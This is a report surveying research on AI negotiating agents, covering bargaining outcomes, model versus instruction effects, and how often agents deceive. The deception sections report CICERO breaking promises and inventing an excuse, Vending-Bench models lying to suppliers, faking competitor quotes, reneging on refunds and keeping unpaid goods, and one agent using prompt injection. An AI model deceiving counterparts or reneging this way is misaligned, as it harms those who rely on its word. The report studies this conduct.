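The results do support Rubinstein's point about patience. Each agent's instructions stated how much each side would lose from delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the surplus was divided. A company that needs a contract soon can also instruct its agent to bargain as if it could wait, and Liang and Xu found that choosing the agent's stated patience well raised the company's payoff.

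Whether agents would lose this much from delay in practice depends on what happens between rounds. Two agents can exchange three offers in seconds. Liang and Xu describe the charge for delay as a stress test, not an estimate of actual losses from waiting. The charge would be more realistic if a manager had to approve each offer, or if the agents were negotiating over space on a truck that leaves tonight.

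### From test cases to real contracts

OpenAI and Google have since replaced all the models that competed with people or served as a comparison in these studies. The DeepMind experiment used models from 2024, so GPT-4o's generosity may be weak evidence of how current agents behave. *LLM Rationalis?* tested only small models, which were not OpenAI's best even at the time. GPT-5 and the models in the supply-contract study are more recent, but they also have successors.

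A newer model isn't necessarily a better negotiator. When the models in *PieArena* bargained with each other without the scaffold, GPT-5 took 58.2% of the surplus on average and the later GPT-5.2 took 50.2%. A company that changes models therefore needs to test its agent again. The two theorems don't depend on the model, but rules that force agents to reveal verified information could change the conditions the theorems assume.

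The student results probably apply best to short negotiations over one price, such as the sale of a used car. *PieArena* cites earlier research in which trained students negotiated about as well as professionals. But its students all came from one school, and they bargained for course credit, feedback and a chance to win money in a lottery. They had at most six rounds and never had to work with the other side afterwards. A professional who expects to renew a contract next year might give up some of the surplus to keep a good supplier, which would lower their score on this test.

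Both studies also gave the agents a clear way to value any deal. In the supply-contract study, the instructions included the profit formulas and the probability of each level of demand. A real purchasing agent has to estimate these from incomplete records, and may also have to judge the cost of a vague delivery clause or a supplier's bankruptcy. However, Liang and Xu deliberately left out the profit checks and human approvals that companies often use. Those safeguards could catch loss-making contracts, but they would not make the agents settle sooner.

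## What gives one agent an advantage over another?

Two agents with the same facts and the same limits can reach very different deals. The cause may be the language model, the instructions from the agent's principal, or the agent's manner, such as how friendly or forceful its messages are. Results from the best-known studies seem to conflict on which matters most. In a competition at MIT, friendly agents did better than ruthless ones. In Anthropic's employee market, telling an agent to be aggressive made no detectable difference, but giving it a better model did.

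### One model, 451 sets of instructions

Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 278 people through LinkedIn and negotiation courses for the MIT competition, which took place online in February 2025. Each participant wrote instructions for an agent without knowing exactly what it would negotiate over. Participants could test drafts on the sale of a used lamp, and in a preliminary round the agents negotiated the sale of a table. After seeing the results, participants revised their instructions for the final round, which covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The rental contract and the job offer each had several terms, so agents could create value as well as claim it.

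Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario. With 254 agents in the preliminary round and 197 in the final, that makes

254 × 253 + 3 × 197 × 196 = 180,098 negotiations

The competition ran many negotiations but tested only 451 sets of instructions. Running the same agent more often makes that agent's score more precise, but it adds little evidence about whether friendly instructions in general beat cold ones.

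Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers chose it partly because it was cheap: a thousand chair negotiations cost about $0.39, compared with $4.89 for the larger GPT-4o. They also used a setting that made its replies fairly predictable, so that differences in results would come mostly from the instructions participants wrote. The competition was therefore a good test of instructions, but it could not show whether a better model would have mattered more.

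### Friendly agents lost fewer deals

Another model, GPT-4.5, read each set of instructions and gave it separate scores from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and trying to understand the counterpart's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own case. An agent can be both warm and dominant. MIT Sloan describes one, "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport above all else and then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It was good at reaching deals and claiming value, and counterparts liked it.

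When failed negotiations were included, warmer agents claimed more value in the price negotiations and earned more points in the rental and job negotiations. They also created more value and left a better impression. More dominant agents also claimed more value in the price negotiations, but dominance had no significant effect on outcomes other than value claimed.

In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and more dominant agents earned more. Warm agents came out ahead overall because they reached deals more often.

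How much this helps depends on what a failed negotiation costs. In the rental and job scenarios, an agent that failed to agree received 500 points, out of a possible 3,500. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations at an average of 1,800 points, while a dominant agent closes 70% at an average of 2,000. Their overall averages are

warm: 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 500 = 1,670

dominant: 0.7 × 2,000 + 0.3 × 500 = 1,550

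If walking away were worth 1,500 points instead of 500, the dominant agent would win by 1,850 to 1,770. A principal with a good outside option therefore has less to lose from a tough agent. The counterpart's alternatives also matter. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even if the other side is cold or disrespectful.

The lower scores in completed deals don't prove that warm agents gave more away. A warm agent may close difficult negotiations that a colder one would lose, and those deals would pull down its average.

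Vaccaro and colleagues also analysed the wording of all the conversations. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked their counterparts more often and used more positive language, and negotiations with these features were more likely to end in a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal. An agent that refuses to compromise tends to cause both long conversations and failed ones, so the length itself probably didn't cause the failures, and limiting the number of messages would not necessarily help.

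The evidence on warmth calls for caution for two reasons. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The ratings of how counterparts felt also came from AI agents. In a validation study, these ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, so they accounted for only about a third of the variation in people's ratings.

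Using GPT-4o-mini may also have exaggerated the benefit of warmth, since that model closed far fewer of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench than the leading models did. If warmth helps mainly by preventing negotiations from breaking down, it should help less between agents whose negotiations rarely do. Repeating the competition with a newer model would test this.

### Preparing before the first offer

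The overall winner of the competition, "NegoMate", owed its success at least partly to preparation. According to MIT Sloan, its creator told it to reason step by step and prepare thoroughly before negotiating. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the instructions that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations, which took the same approach. Before bargaining, the agent had to work through:

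- its role and its goals, in order of importance
- the value of each feature or term
- an acceptable price range and the point at which it would walk away
- the counterpart's likely priorities, and what each side knew that the other did not
- several possible strategies, which it compared before choosing one

The agent also had to hide these notes from its counterpart. It did well for its principal, ranking in the 99th percentile for creating value, and only one agent in the competition left counterparts more satisfied.

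Negotiation courses have taught most of these steps for decades, but people often skip some for lack of time or attention. Software can go through the whole list before every negotiation, even when there are thousands. At least one tactic that no course teaches also worked in the competition. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, though it ranked near the bottom for the impression it left.

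One successful agent is weak evidence that preparation works in general, and the researchers did not compare agents with and without it. Another reason for doubt is that Cosentino and colleagues' agents didn't reliably benefit from knowing what the counterpart wanted. The final terms depended more on the opening offers than on how important each term was to each side. Cosentino's team then required agents to say what they wanted in return for a concession before making an offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

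The two studies may be compatible. The winning preparation included setting a price range and a walk-away point, while Cosentino and colleagues tested what agents did with knowledge of the other side. If opening offers matter so much, the most useful part of preparation may be choosing the numbers, though neither study isolates that step.

Telling a model to prepare may also help less with newer models, because many already reason before they answer. The planning scaffold in *PieArena*, for instance, barely changed GPT-5's results.

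### The same goods, sold by two models

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran its employee market four times with the same 69 people, varying the model behind their agents. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. People carried out the 186 deals from one of the all-Opus markets. They didn't find out which market was the real one until they had completed a survey.

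People were assigned models at random, so those with the best goods or the clearest instructions weren't more likely to have Opus. The researchers also compared each item with itself across the markets, so an agent didn't look more skilled just because it was selling a snowboard rather than ping-pong balls.

| Outcome | Difference when Opus replaced Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
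| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No, but close |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a seven-point scale | 0.22 points higher | No |

The average item cost about $20, so each price effect was roughly an eighth of the price. On these estimates, an item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. A simpler comparison gave a similar result. Opus got $3.64 more on average for the 44 items that it sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus opened at $60 for the lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and sold it for $35.

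Anthropic also reports average prices of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. These averages cover different items, so the adjusted figures, which show a smaller gap, are more reliable. Even the adjusted figures include only items that sold. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have been better at finding promising deals, which would make its effect on price look larger than it was. Finding such deals also benefits the principal, but it is a different skill from bargaining.

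The advantage of a better model can be much smaller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. The gap may be smaller because a phone has a well-known retail price, while the right price for an old folding bicycle is hard to judge.

### Telling an agent to be aggressive

Some participants in the employee market asked for a tough agent. One wanted it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and mark which participants had given aggressive instructions, then compared their results with everyone else's.

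Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell their goods. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could have been due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which could also have been due to chance.

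The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent wrote in that voice throughout, including when negotiating for the bicycle. Anthropic therefore doubts that the agents ignored requests to be aggressive.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, however, because people chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone, was 0.778, which implies a standard error of about $2 and a plausible range from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. The experiment might therefore have missed a saving from aggressive instructions as large as the one from Opus.

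An asking price is also an instruction, and "ask for $80" is more definite than "be tough". Adjusting for asking prices removes the effect of telling the agent what to ask for. Sellers may have asked for more because their goods were better, so the $6 does not prove that a high asking price helps the seller. But Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers strongly influenced the final terms. A principal may gain more from choosing the opening price carefully than from telling the agent how tough to be.

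Anthropic also cites a conflicting result from Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

### Would anyone notice a weaker agent?

After the four markets closed, participants ranked them by what their agents had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight participants had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. Participants also rated Opus's and Haiku's deals as almost equally fair.

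The survey was small (61 people started it and 52 finished), so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The satisfaction result is compatible with an advantage for Opus of up to about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. The survey therefore doesn't show that people can't tell a good agent from a bad one.

Still, these participants had the unusual advantage of being able to compare four sets of results side by side. Someone who sends a single agent to sell a bicycle sees one price and never learns what a better agent would have got. Anthropic worries that gaps between agents could add to inequality without the losers realising it. No participant lost money this way in the experiment, since every agent in the real market ran on Opus. Losing $2 on a cheap second-hand item is also easier to overlook than losing the same percentage on a car.

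### Trading books after a five-minute chat

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* described a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books to each other and bargained over swaps, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how well the agent understood that person's taste. The agent and the person preferred the same book in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, whereas random guessing would match on 22 or 23. Anthropic calls the 61% result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents learned only a little from it.

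The agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their principals. An agent that bargains very well can still get a book its principal doesn't want. Knowing the principal's wishes may therefore be another source of advantage, which the comparison of models and instructions leaves out. If two agents trade equally well, the one whose principal has explained more clearly what they want may get the better result.

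Anthropic's researchers then reran each office's market dozens of times, varying the models and instructions themselves. The model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. This supports the pattern in the employee market and removes one of its weaknesses, which was that participants chose whether their own agents would be aggressive. But Anthropic ran both experiments among its own employees, and because it sells AI models, it has an interest in showing that better models are worth having.

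### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each study could have detected.

| Study | Model | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT competition | The same for every agent | Each participant wrote their own |
| Project Deal | Two models, assigned at random in two markets | Each participant chose their own |
| Project Swap, reruns | Varied by the researchers | Varied by the researchers |
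| Bergemann and colleagues | Five models | The same for every agent |

The MIT competition used the same model throughout, so it could only measure the effects of instructions. Bergemann and colleagues instead varied the model while keeping the instructions fixed, and found that the choice of model had large effects. Because each study varied only one of the two, neither can show whether the model or the instructions matter more.

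A recent announcement from Yale probably describes Dirk Bergemann's study, so it should not count as separate evidence. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that on December 5 Yale highlighted an analysis of bargaining between five leading models, which Yale said offers "some of the clearest answers yet" about which model comes out ahead and why. The article doesn't name the researchers, the models or the winner, but Bergemann is an economist at Yale, and his study also covered 15,000 negotiations between five models.

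Even a study that varies both the model and the instructions does not give a general answer, because the result depends on how much the models differ from one another and how much the instructions do. Suppose the choice of model raises or lowers an agent's gain by $2, and the choice of instructions independently raises or lowers it by $1. The variance, a measure of spread, is then 2² + 1² = 5, and the model accounts for 4 of the 5, or 80%. Now suppose everyone uses one of two similar models, which raise or lower the gain by only $0.50. The model's part of the variance falls to 0.25 out of 1.25, or 20%, although the instructions still raise or lower the gain by $1.

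*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) analyses 1,049 games among fifteen agents, in which one agent held some money and another asked for a share of it. Which agent held the money explained about half the variance in how much was transferred, while which agent asked for it explained about 2%. When the researchers left out the most extreme agents, the gap narrowed considerably, to 22% for the holder and 4% for the asker.

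In the same experiment, rewriting the request did not change the outcome. The holder in this game had nothing to gain from a deal, since it lost every dollar it gave away, so a friendly request could not help by keeping talks from breaking down. In the MIT scenarios, where friendly language was associated with better outcomes, both sides usually did better with a deal than without one, so an agent that kept the conversation going could earn something for its principal.

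The game's results are also limited because the money was fictional and the agent asking for it was not allowed to deceive. Part of the difference between holders may reflect how strictly each model followed its instructions, and the researchers note that a more neutral prompt could reduce that difference. If so, the model and the instructions are not fully separate causes, because the same sentence can make one model give less and have little effect on another.

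Other results show that instructions can matter a great deal, even with a capable model. In AgenticPay, personality prompts roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's score, though that score rewards an even split and not a gain for the principal. These results suggest that the null result for aggressive instructions in Anthropic's market applies to short requests about style, which employees made in an interview. The winning instructions at MIT gave the agent a procedure to follow, and nobody in the employee market seems to have tried anything similar.

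The evidence supports paying for a better model when the alternative is much weaker, as Haiku was compared with Opus. When two models are similar in quality, careful instructions may matter more than the choice of model. Thorough instructions cost little to write, and a company can test them by having the same agent negotiate against the same counterparts with and without the instructions.

### Volunteers and cheap goods

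The people in these studies differed from typical buyers and sellers. About 31% of the MIT participants reported considerable or extensive negotiation experience, and only 4% had never used AI. Those who entered were interested enough to spend time writing and revising instructions, so their agents may have been better prepared than most people's would be. The participants competed for public recognition, a training course and free admission to a conference, and risked none of their own money.

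Anthropic's volunteers were its own employees, and its models represented them. In Project Deal they also traded with colleagues, using $100 that Anthropic had given them, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. Few people in such a market have a strong reason to write the most aggressive instructions they can, or to look for weaknesses in another person's agent. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that companies deploying agents would face quite different incentives.

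Larger stakes could change the results in either direction. A professional might write far better instructions for a $10 million contract than anyone would for a used chair, which would make instructions matter more. But a counterpart with as much at stake would look harder for mistakes, and a weak model could then cost its principal much more than $2.

The MIT negotiations also ended after a single deal, so agents had no chance to remember how a counterpart had treated them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that friendliness could help more when the two sides expect to meet again, because trust can build over time. But it might help less if counterparts learn that a friendly agent will usually settle.

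## Do negotiating agents deceive, and how well do they persuade?

A friendly agent isn't necessarily an honest one. An agent that thanks a buyer for every offer may also invent a rival bidder.

To deceive someone is to make them believe something false on purpose. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can do anything on purpose, so researchers usually test for deception by comparing an agent's messages with the facts in its instructions or with the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

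### Five ways to get $60 for a bicycle

Suppose a seller's minimum is $40, because a dealer has offered that much, and the seller's agent wants $60.

| Conduct | What the agent writes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the limit | "I'd rather not discuss my minimum." | The minimum is $40 |
| Bluffing about the limit | "I can't go below $60." | The minimum is $40 |
| Stating a false fact | "A dealer offered me $60 this morning." | The dealer offered $40 |
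| Misleading with a true statement | "Three people have asked about it today." | All three lost interest |
| Making a promise it won't keep | "Pay $60 and I'll deliver it on Saturday." | The seller has no plan to deliver |

Withholding information leaves the buyer no worse informed than before, and any agent that bargains over a price needs to be able to do it. The bluff and the invented offer are both meant to make the buyer think $60 is the least the seller will take. A buyer can easily discount the bluff, since a seller with any minimum might say the same thing. But whether a dealer made an offer is a matter of fact, and a buyer who believes the offer is real has a concrete reason to pay more.

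Misleading with true statements is the hardest form of deception to catch, because software that checks each sentence against the facts would find nothing wrong. A false promise is also hard to identify, because honest promises get broken too. For example, a seller may promise someone a bicycle in good faith and then be unable to deliver it because it was stolen. To call a promise deceptive, one has to know what the agent planned when it made the promise.

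A bluff can also be about preferences, as when Facebook's agents in 2017 feigned interest in items that were worthless to them.

### Is bluffing part of the game?

The business writer Albert Carr defended bluffing in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968). He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for betting heavily on a weak hand. In his view, a false statement is not a lie in the ordinary sense if everyone involved knows not to expect the truth.

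A teaching outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's claims about how business works from his moral conclusions. Carr claimed that typical business practices break the rules of private morality, that many business people accept this, and that refusing to take part puts a person at a serious disadvantage. These claims could all be true without making bluffing right, so his conclusion depends on the comparison with poker.

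Lee, in *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*, suggests asking what about poker might exempt it from ordinary morality, and whether business shares that feature. The obvious candidate is consent, since poker players choose to sit down, know that others will bluff and decide how much to risk. A supplier that depends on one large customer has much less choice. Theology of Work, a Christian publisher on the ethics of work, likewise argues that bluffing seems acceptable only because people assume everyone knows the rules.

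Another difficulty with Carr's defence is that it works best for the bluffs that have the least effect on the price. If buyers expect sellers to bluff, "I can't go below $60" deceives nobody, but it also gives buyers little reason to pay more. A bluff earns money mainly when someone takes it at least partly seriously. Carr also went beyond price limits and excused an older job applicant who lied about his age.

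The American Bar Association has a narrower rule for lawyers. Rule 4.1 of its Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person while representing a client. According to the official comment, some statements ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact under accepted conventions in negotiation, such as estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement.

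A lawyer selling the bicycle could therefore usually say "I can't go below $60", but inventing the dealer's offer would be much riskier. Under the comment, partly true but misleading statements can also amount to misrepresentation. In a 2006 formal opinion, the association gave the example of an employer's lawyer who tells a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing it would cost $20. That is a false statement of material fact, even though the lawyer makes it to win a better deal.

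The rule covers lawyers, not software or ordinary sellers, and liability for an agent's misstatements is a separate question. But developers could still use the rule as a test, because an agent's instructions usually contain both its limit and the relevant facts.

### When the buyer doesn't know the rules

The comment relies on "generally accepted conventions", but a convention only protects people who know about it. Most people who answer a classified advertisement for a bicycle know that the asking price is negotiable. Someone asking a phone company's chat assistant for a cheaper plan may not realise that the assistant is bargaining.

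Software may also make a bluff more believable. A customer may suspect a tactic when a human salesperson says "$60 is the lowest I can go", but from a chatbot the same words sound like a report of what the company's system allows, which the customer can't check. A company that wanted to rely on Carr's defence would at least have to tell customers that the assistant negotiates and that its stated limits may not be final. Few companies would want to say this, since it would make the bluff less effective.

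Companies could defend agents that bluff by arguing that consumers have long dealt with car dealers who do the same, and that many have learned to be suspicious. This defence depends on customers knowing that they are in a negotiation, as they do with a car dealer. It is strong between two professional buyers, weaker at a car dealership and very weak in a chat that looks like customer service.

### CICERO and the changing plan

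Meta's CICERO shows how an agent can mislead people even when its designers try to make it honest. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Each turn, players talk in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them together. They need allies to make progress, but the rules don't force them to keep promises.

Meta's researchers described the system in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022). It produced a message in four steps:

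- It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
- A planning module chose a good move for CICERO, given those predictions and how people tend to play.
- A language model wrote several possible messages that fitted the planned moves, both CICERO's own and those it wanted from the person it was writing to.
- Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would hurt CICERO, for instance by warning a player of an attack.

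The planned moves, which Meta called "intents", gave the designers control over what the language model wrote. If CICERO planned to support an army in Belgium, the language model would offer that support rather than write whatever a human player might say. The designers also trained the language model on human messages they had selected as truthful. But the last filter made CICERO withhold its plans when revealing them would put it at a disadvantage.

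Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It averaged a score of 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and placed in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Meta's researchers described CICERO as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. Mike Lewis, who had also led the work on Facebook's 2017 agents, said it never intentionally backstabbed anyone. Its messages matched its plans at the time, but it sometimes changed those plans later.

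Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *AI Deception*. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise. Park's team argues that a change of mind can't explain this, because CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise. In another case, a player asked CICERO where it had been during a ten-minute technical outage, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

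CICERO's claim about a girlfriend was false, whatever the planner was doing. It probably came from the language model's imitation of human chat, since it had nothing to do with any move. The promise to England is harder to classify, though the effect on England was the same either way. The order of events supports Park and colleagues, but we can't tell from the messages alone which moves the planner had chosen when CICERO wrote to England, and the filters didn't catch every contradiction.

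Meta's claim concerned whether CICERO's messages were honest when it sent them, while Park and colleagues also considered whether it kept its commitments. An agent that recalculates its plan after every message can make a sincere promise and drop it minutes later. That sincerity is little help to a supplier that has already ordered materials based on the promise.

Deception doesn't seem to explain CICERO's victories, however. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between people and CICERO. CICERO consistently outplayed people, mostly through good tactics, but its ability to persuade and deceive was limited.

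### How often do language models lie when they bargain?

*PieArena*'s figure of about 40 false claims per 100 messages for Gemini 3 Pro combines invented facts, false statements about the agent's own limit and false claims about the rules. Some of these are therefore bluffs that the comment to Rule 4.1 would ordinarily allow a lawyer to make. The AI judge didn't count withholding information, vague remarks such as "budget is tight" or true statements used to mislead.

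The rates also depended on what the agents were negotiating. The table shows false claims per 100 messages when the agents ran without the planning scaffold. In the last column, another AI judge rates from 0 to 100 how good a business partner the agent seemed in the negotiations over several terms.

| Model | Price only | Several terms | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 23 | 64 |
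| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 23 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 33 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 20 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 48 | 66 |
| Grok 4 | 21 | 7 | 62 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 12 | 3 | 57 |

Most of these models lied more when they were negotiating only over price, though Gemini 3 Pro was a clear exception. The researchers suggest that an agent with nothing else to trade relies more on claims about costs, deadlines and other quotes, which the counterpart can't check.

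The models that made the fewest false claims didn't have the best reputations. In the negotiations with several terms, GPT-5.2 made about ten times as many false claims as Grok 3 Mini, but its reputation score was ten points higher. The judge scored reputation from the conversation alone, without either side's instructions, so it couldn't tell when a claimed limit was false. A real counterpart can't tell either, so a satisfaction survey after a negotiation may measure politeness more than honesty.

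GPT-5 counted the lies, and two people checked a sample of 96 conversations. The two people's counts correlated at 0.64 with each other, and GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.76 with their average. These figures are reasonable for such a subjective task, but small differences between models mean little. Judges from the GPT family counted about six more lies per 100 messages for GPT models than other judges' counts would suggest, but excluding judges from a model's own family barely changed the ranking.

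The planning scaffold cut Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate of false claims from 27 to 19 per 100 messages but raised GPT-4.1's from 33 to 46, so a company can't assume that adding a planner will make its agent more honest.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used a scale that also covers misleading statements and withholding information. Five models bargained against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Their instructions included a role, a reservation price and a short description of their situation, such as that of a market vendor who wants a modest profit. In some negotiations, one agent was given both sides' reservation prices, while the other was given its own and only a range for its counterpart's.

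GPT-5.2, one of the five bargaining models, also judged how honest the informed agent was. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant helping fully even against the agent's own interest. When only one side was informed, every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest overall, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B were the most honest.

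In one example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a true minimum of $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price", 51% more than its minimum. That is misleading but arguably an opinion. In another, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one, which is a plain bluff. A second judge, GLM 5.2, found outright lies more often than GPT-5.2 did. The two judges agreed closely on which experiments produced less honest agents, but not on the boundary between misleading and lying. The low averages are therefore more reliable than the claim that these models rarely lie outright.

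In the same negotiations, the uninformed agents on the other side were fairly trusting, scoring from 2.3 to 2.7 on a credulity scale where 2 meant evaluating claims critically and 4 meant complete trust.

AI agents seem to deceive often even without permission, so developers can't make them honest just by not telling them to lie. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied agents that bid for work, and found deception in more than 84% of cases even when the instructions didn't mention it. Explicit permission made the agents deceive more heavily. For example, GPT-5's "deception density", a measure of how frequently it lied, rose from 0.64 to 0.78.

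### False claims in a vending-machine business

Most bargaining tests last a few messages, but *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and handles customer complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines. Andon Labs has published examples of deception by successive models.

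Some of the clearest examples of deception are lies to suppliers. According to Claude World, a blog about Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". The claim got it a 40% price cut, but it had been buying from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. This is the same tactic as the bicycle seller's made-up $60 offer from the dealer.

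Claude Opus 4.6 also broke promises to customers. It agreed to refund one customer for an expired Snickers bar and then backed out, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. This was probably not an oversight, because the model listed avoiding refunds as a successful strategy in its review of the year.

Models also broke promises to each other. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes an Arena game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell water below $2.15 a bottle, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus complained to Sol but declined to report it to the simulated head office, on the grounds that the move was competitive, not fraudulent.

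Models other than Claude do this too. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid that suppliers had sent duplicate shipments, and wrote this down as a policy.

These records show what models can and will do under pressure, but they are weaker evidence of how often models would behave this way in a real business. Andon Labs' instructions told the models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, which a model could read as permission to cheat. The published examples are also only a selection, and they don't include a rate of lies per message.

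A model may also realise that the people it is dealing with are fictional. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. Lying to a fictional supplier harms nobody, so a model that knows it is in a simulation might behave better outside it. But an agent can't always tell a simulation from reality, and one that mistook a real supplier for a fictional one would do real harm.

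### Does honesty cost an agent money?

A lie pays if the counterpart is likely enough to believe it. Suppose an honest seller with a minimum of $40 would get $55 for the bicycle, a gain of $15. By inventing an offer from the dealer, the seller could get $62, a gain of $22. But with probability q the buyer finds out and leaves, and the seller gains nothing. The lie pays on average if

22 × (1 − q) > 15, which means q < 7/22, or about 32%

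Now suppose the buyer and seller expect to make four more deals, each worth $15 to the seller, and the buyer will never return after catching a lie. Honesty is worth 5 × 15 = $75, while lying once is worth (22 + 60) × (1 − q). Lying earns more only if q is below 7/82, about 8.5%. An honest agent gives up more in a single sale to a stranger than in a long relationship with a supplier. Most experiments test the single sale.

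Even in *PieArena*'s negotiations with several terms, the measured advantage of lying is small. An agent that made more false claims than its counterpart tended to get a larger share of the surplus, by about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying. On the $40 surplus from a bicycle with delivery, that would be about 75 cents. The analysis covers only completed deals that benefited both sides, so it leaves out any negotiations that failed because of lies. It also can't prove that the lies caused the gain, because an agent that lies more may also bargain harder.

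In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, deception by informed agents didn't win them better prices. The uninformed agent took most of the surplus, although economic theory predicts that the informed agent would. Uninformed buyers took between 58% and 70%, depending on the model, when only the seller knew both limits, and uninformed sellers took between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew them.

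The offers seem to be most of the reason. An uninformed rice seller might know only that the buyer's limit was between $2.10 and $3.00, so it would open near $3.00. Uninformed agents opened beyond the counterpart's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations. They then conceded more than agents in negotiations where both sides knew both limits, but still finished ahead. Informed agents wrote misleading messages but made softer offers, perhaps because knowing that a deal was possible made them keener to settle. The experiment had no truthful informed agents for comparison, so the lies may still have helped a little.

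Training a negotiating agent for profit can make it less honest. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its gain from each deal, not on deception itself. Trained as a buyer, it lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained as a seller, it raised prices by between 35% and 47% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. With one training method, buyers facing it paid more than their own limit on average.

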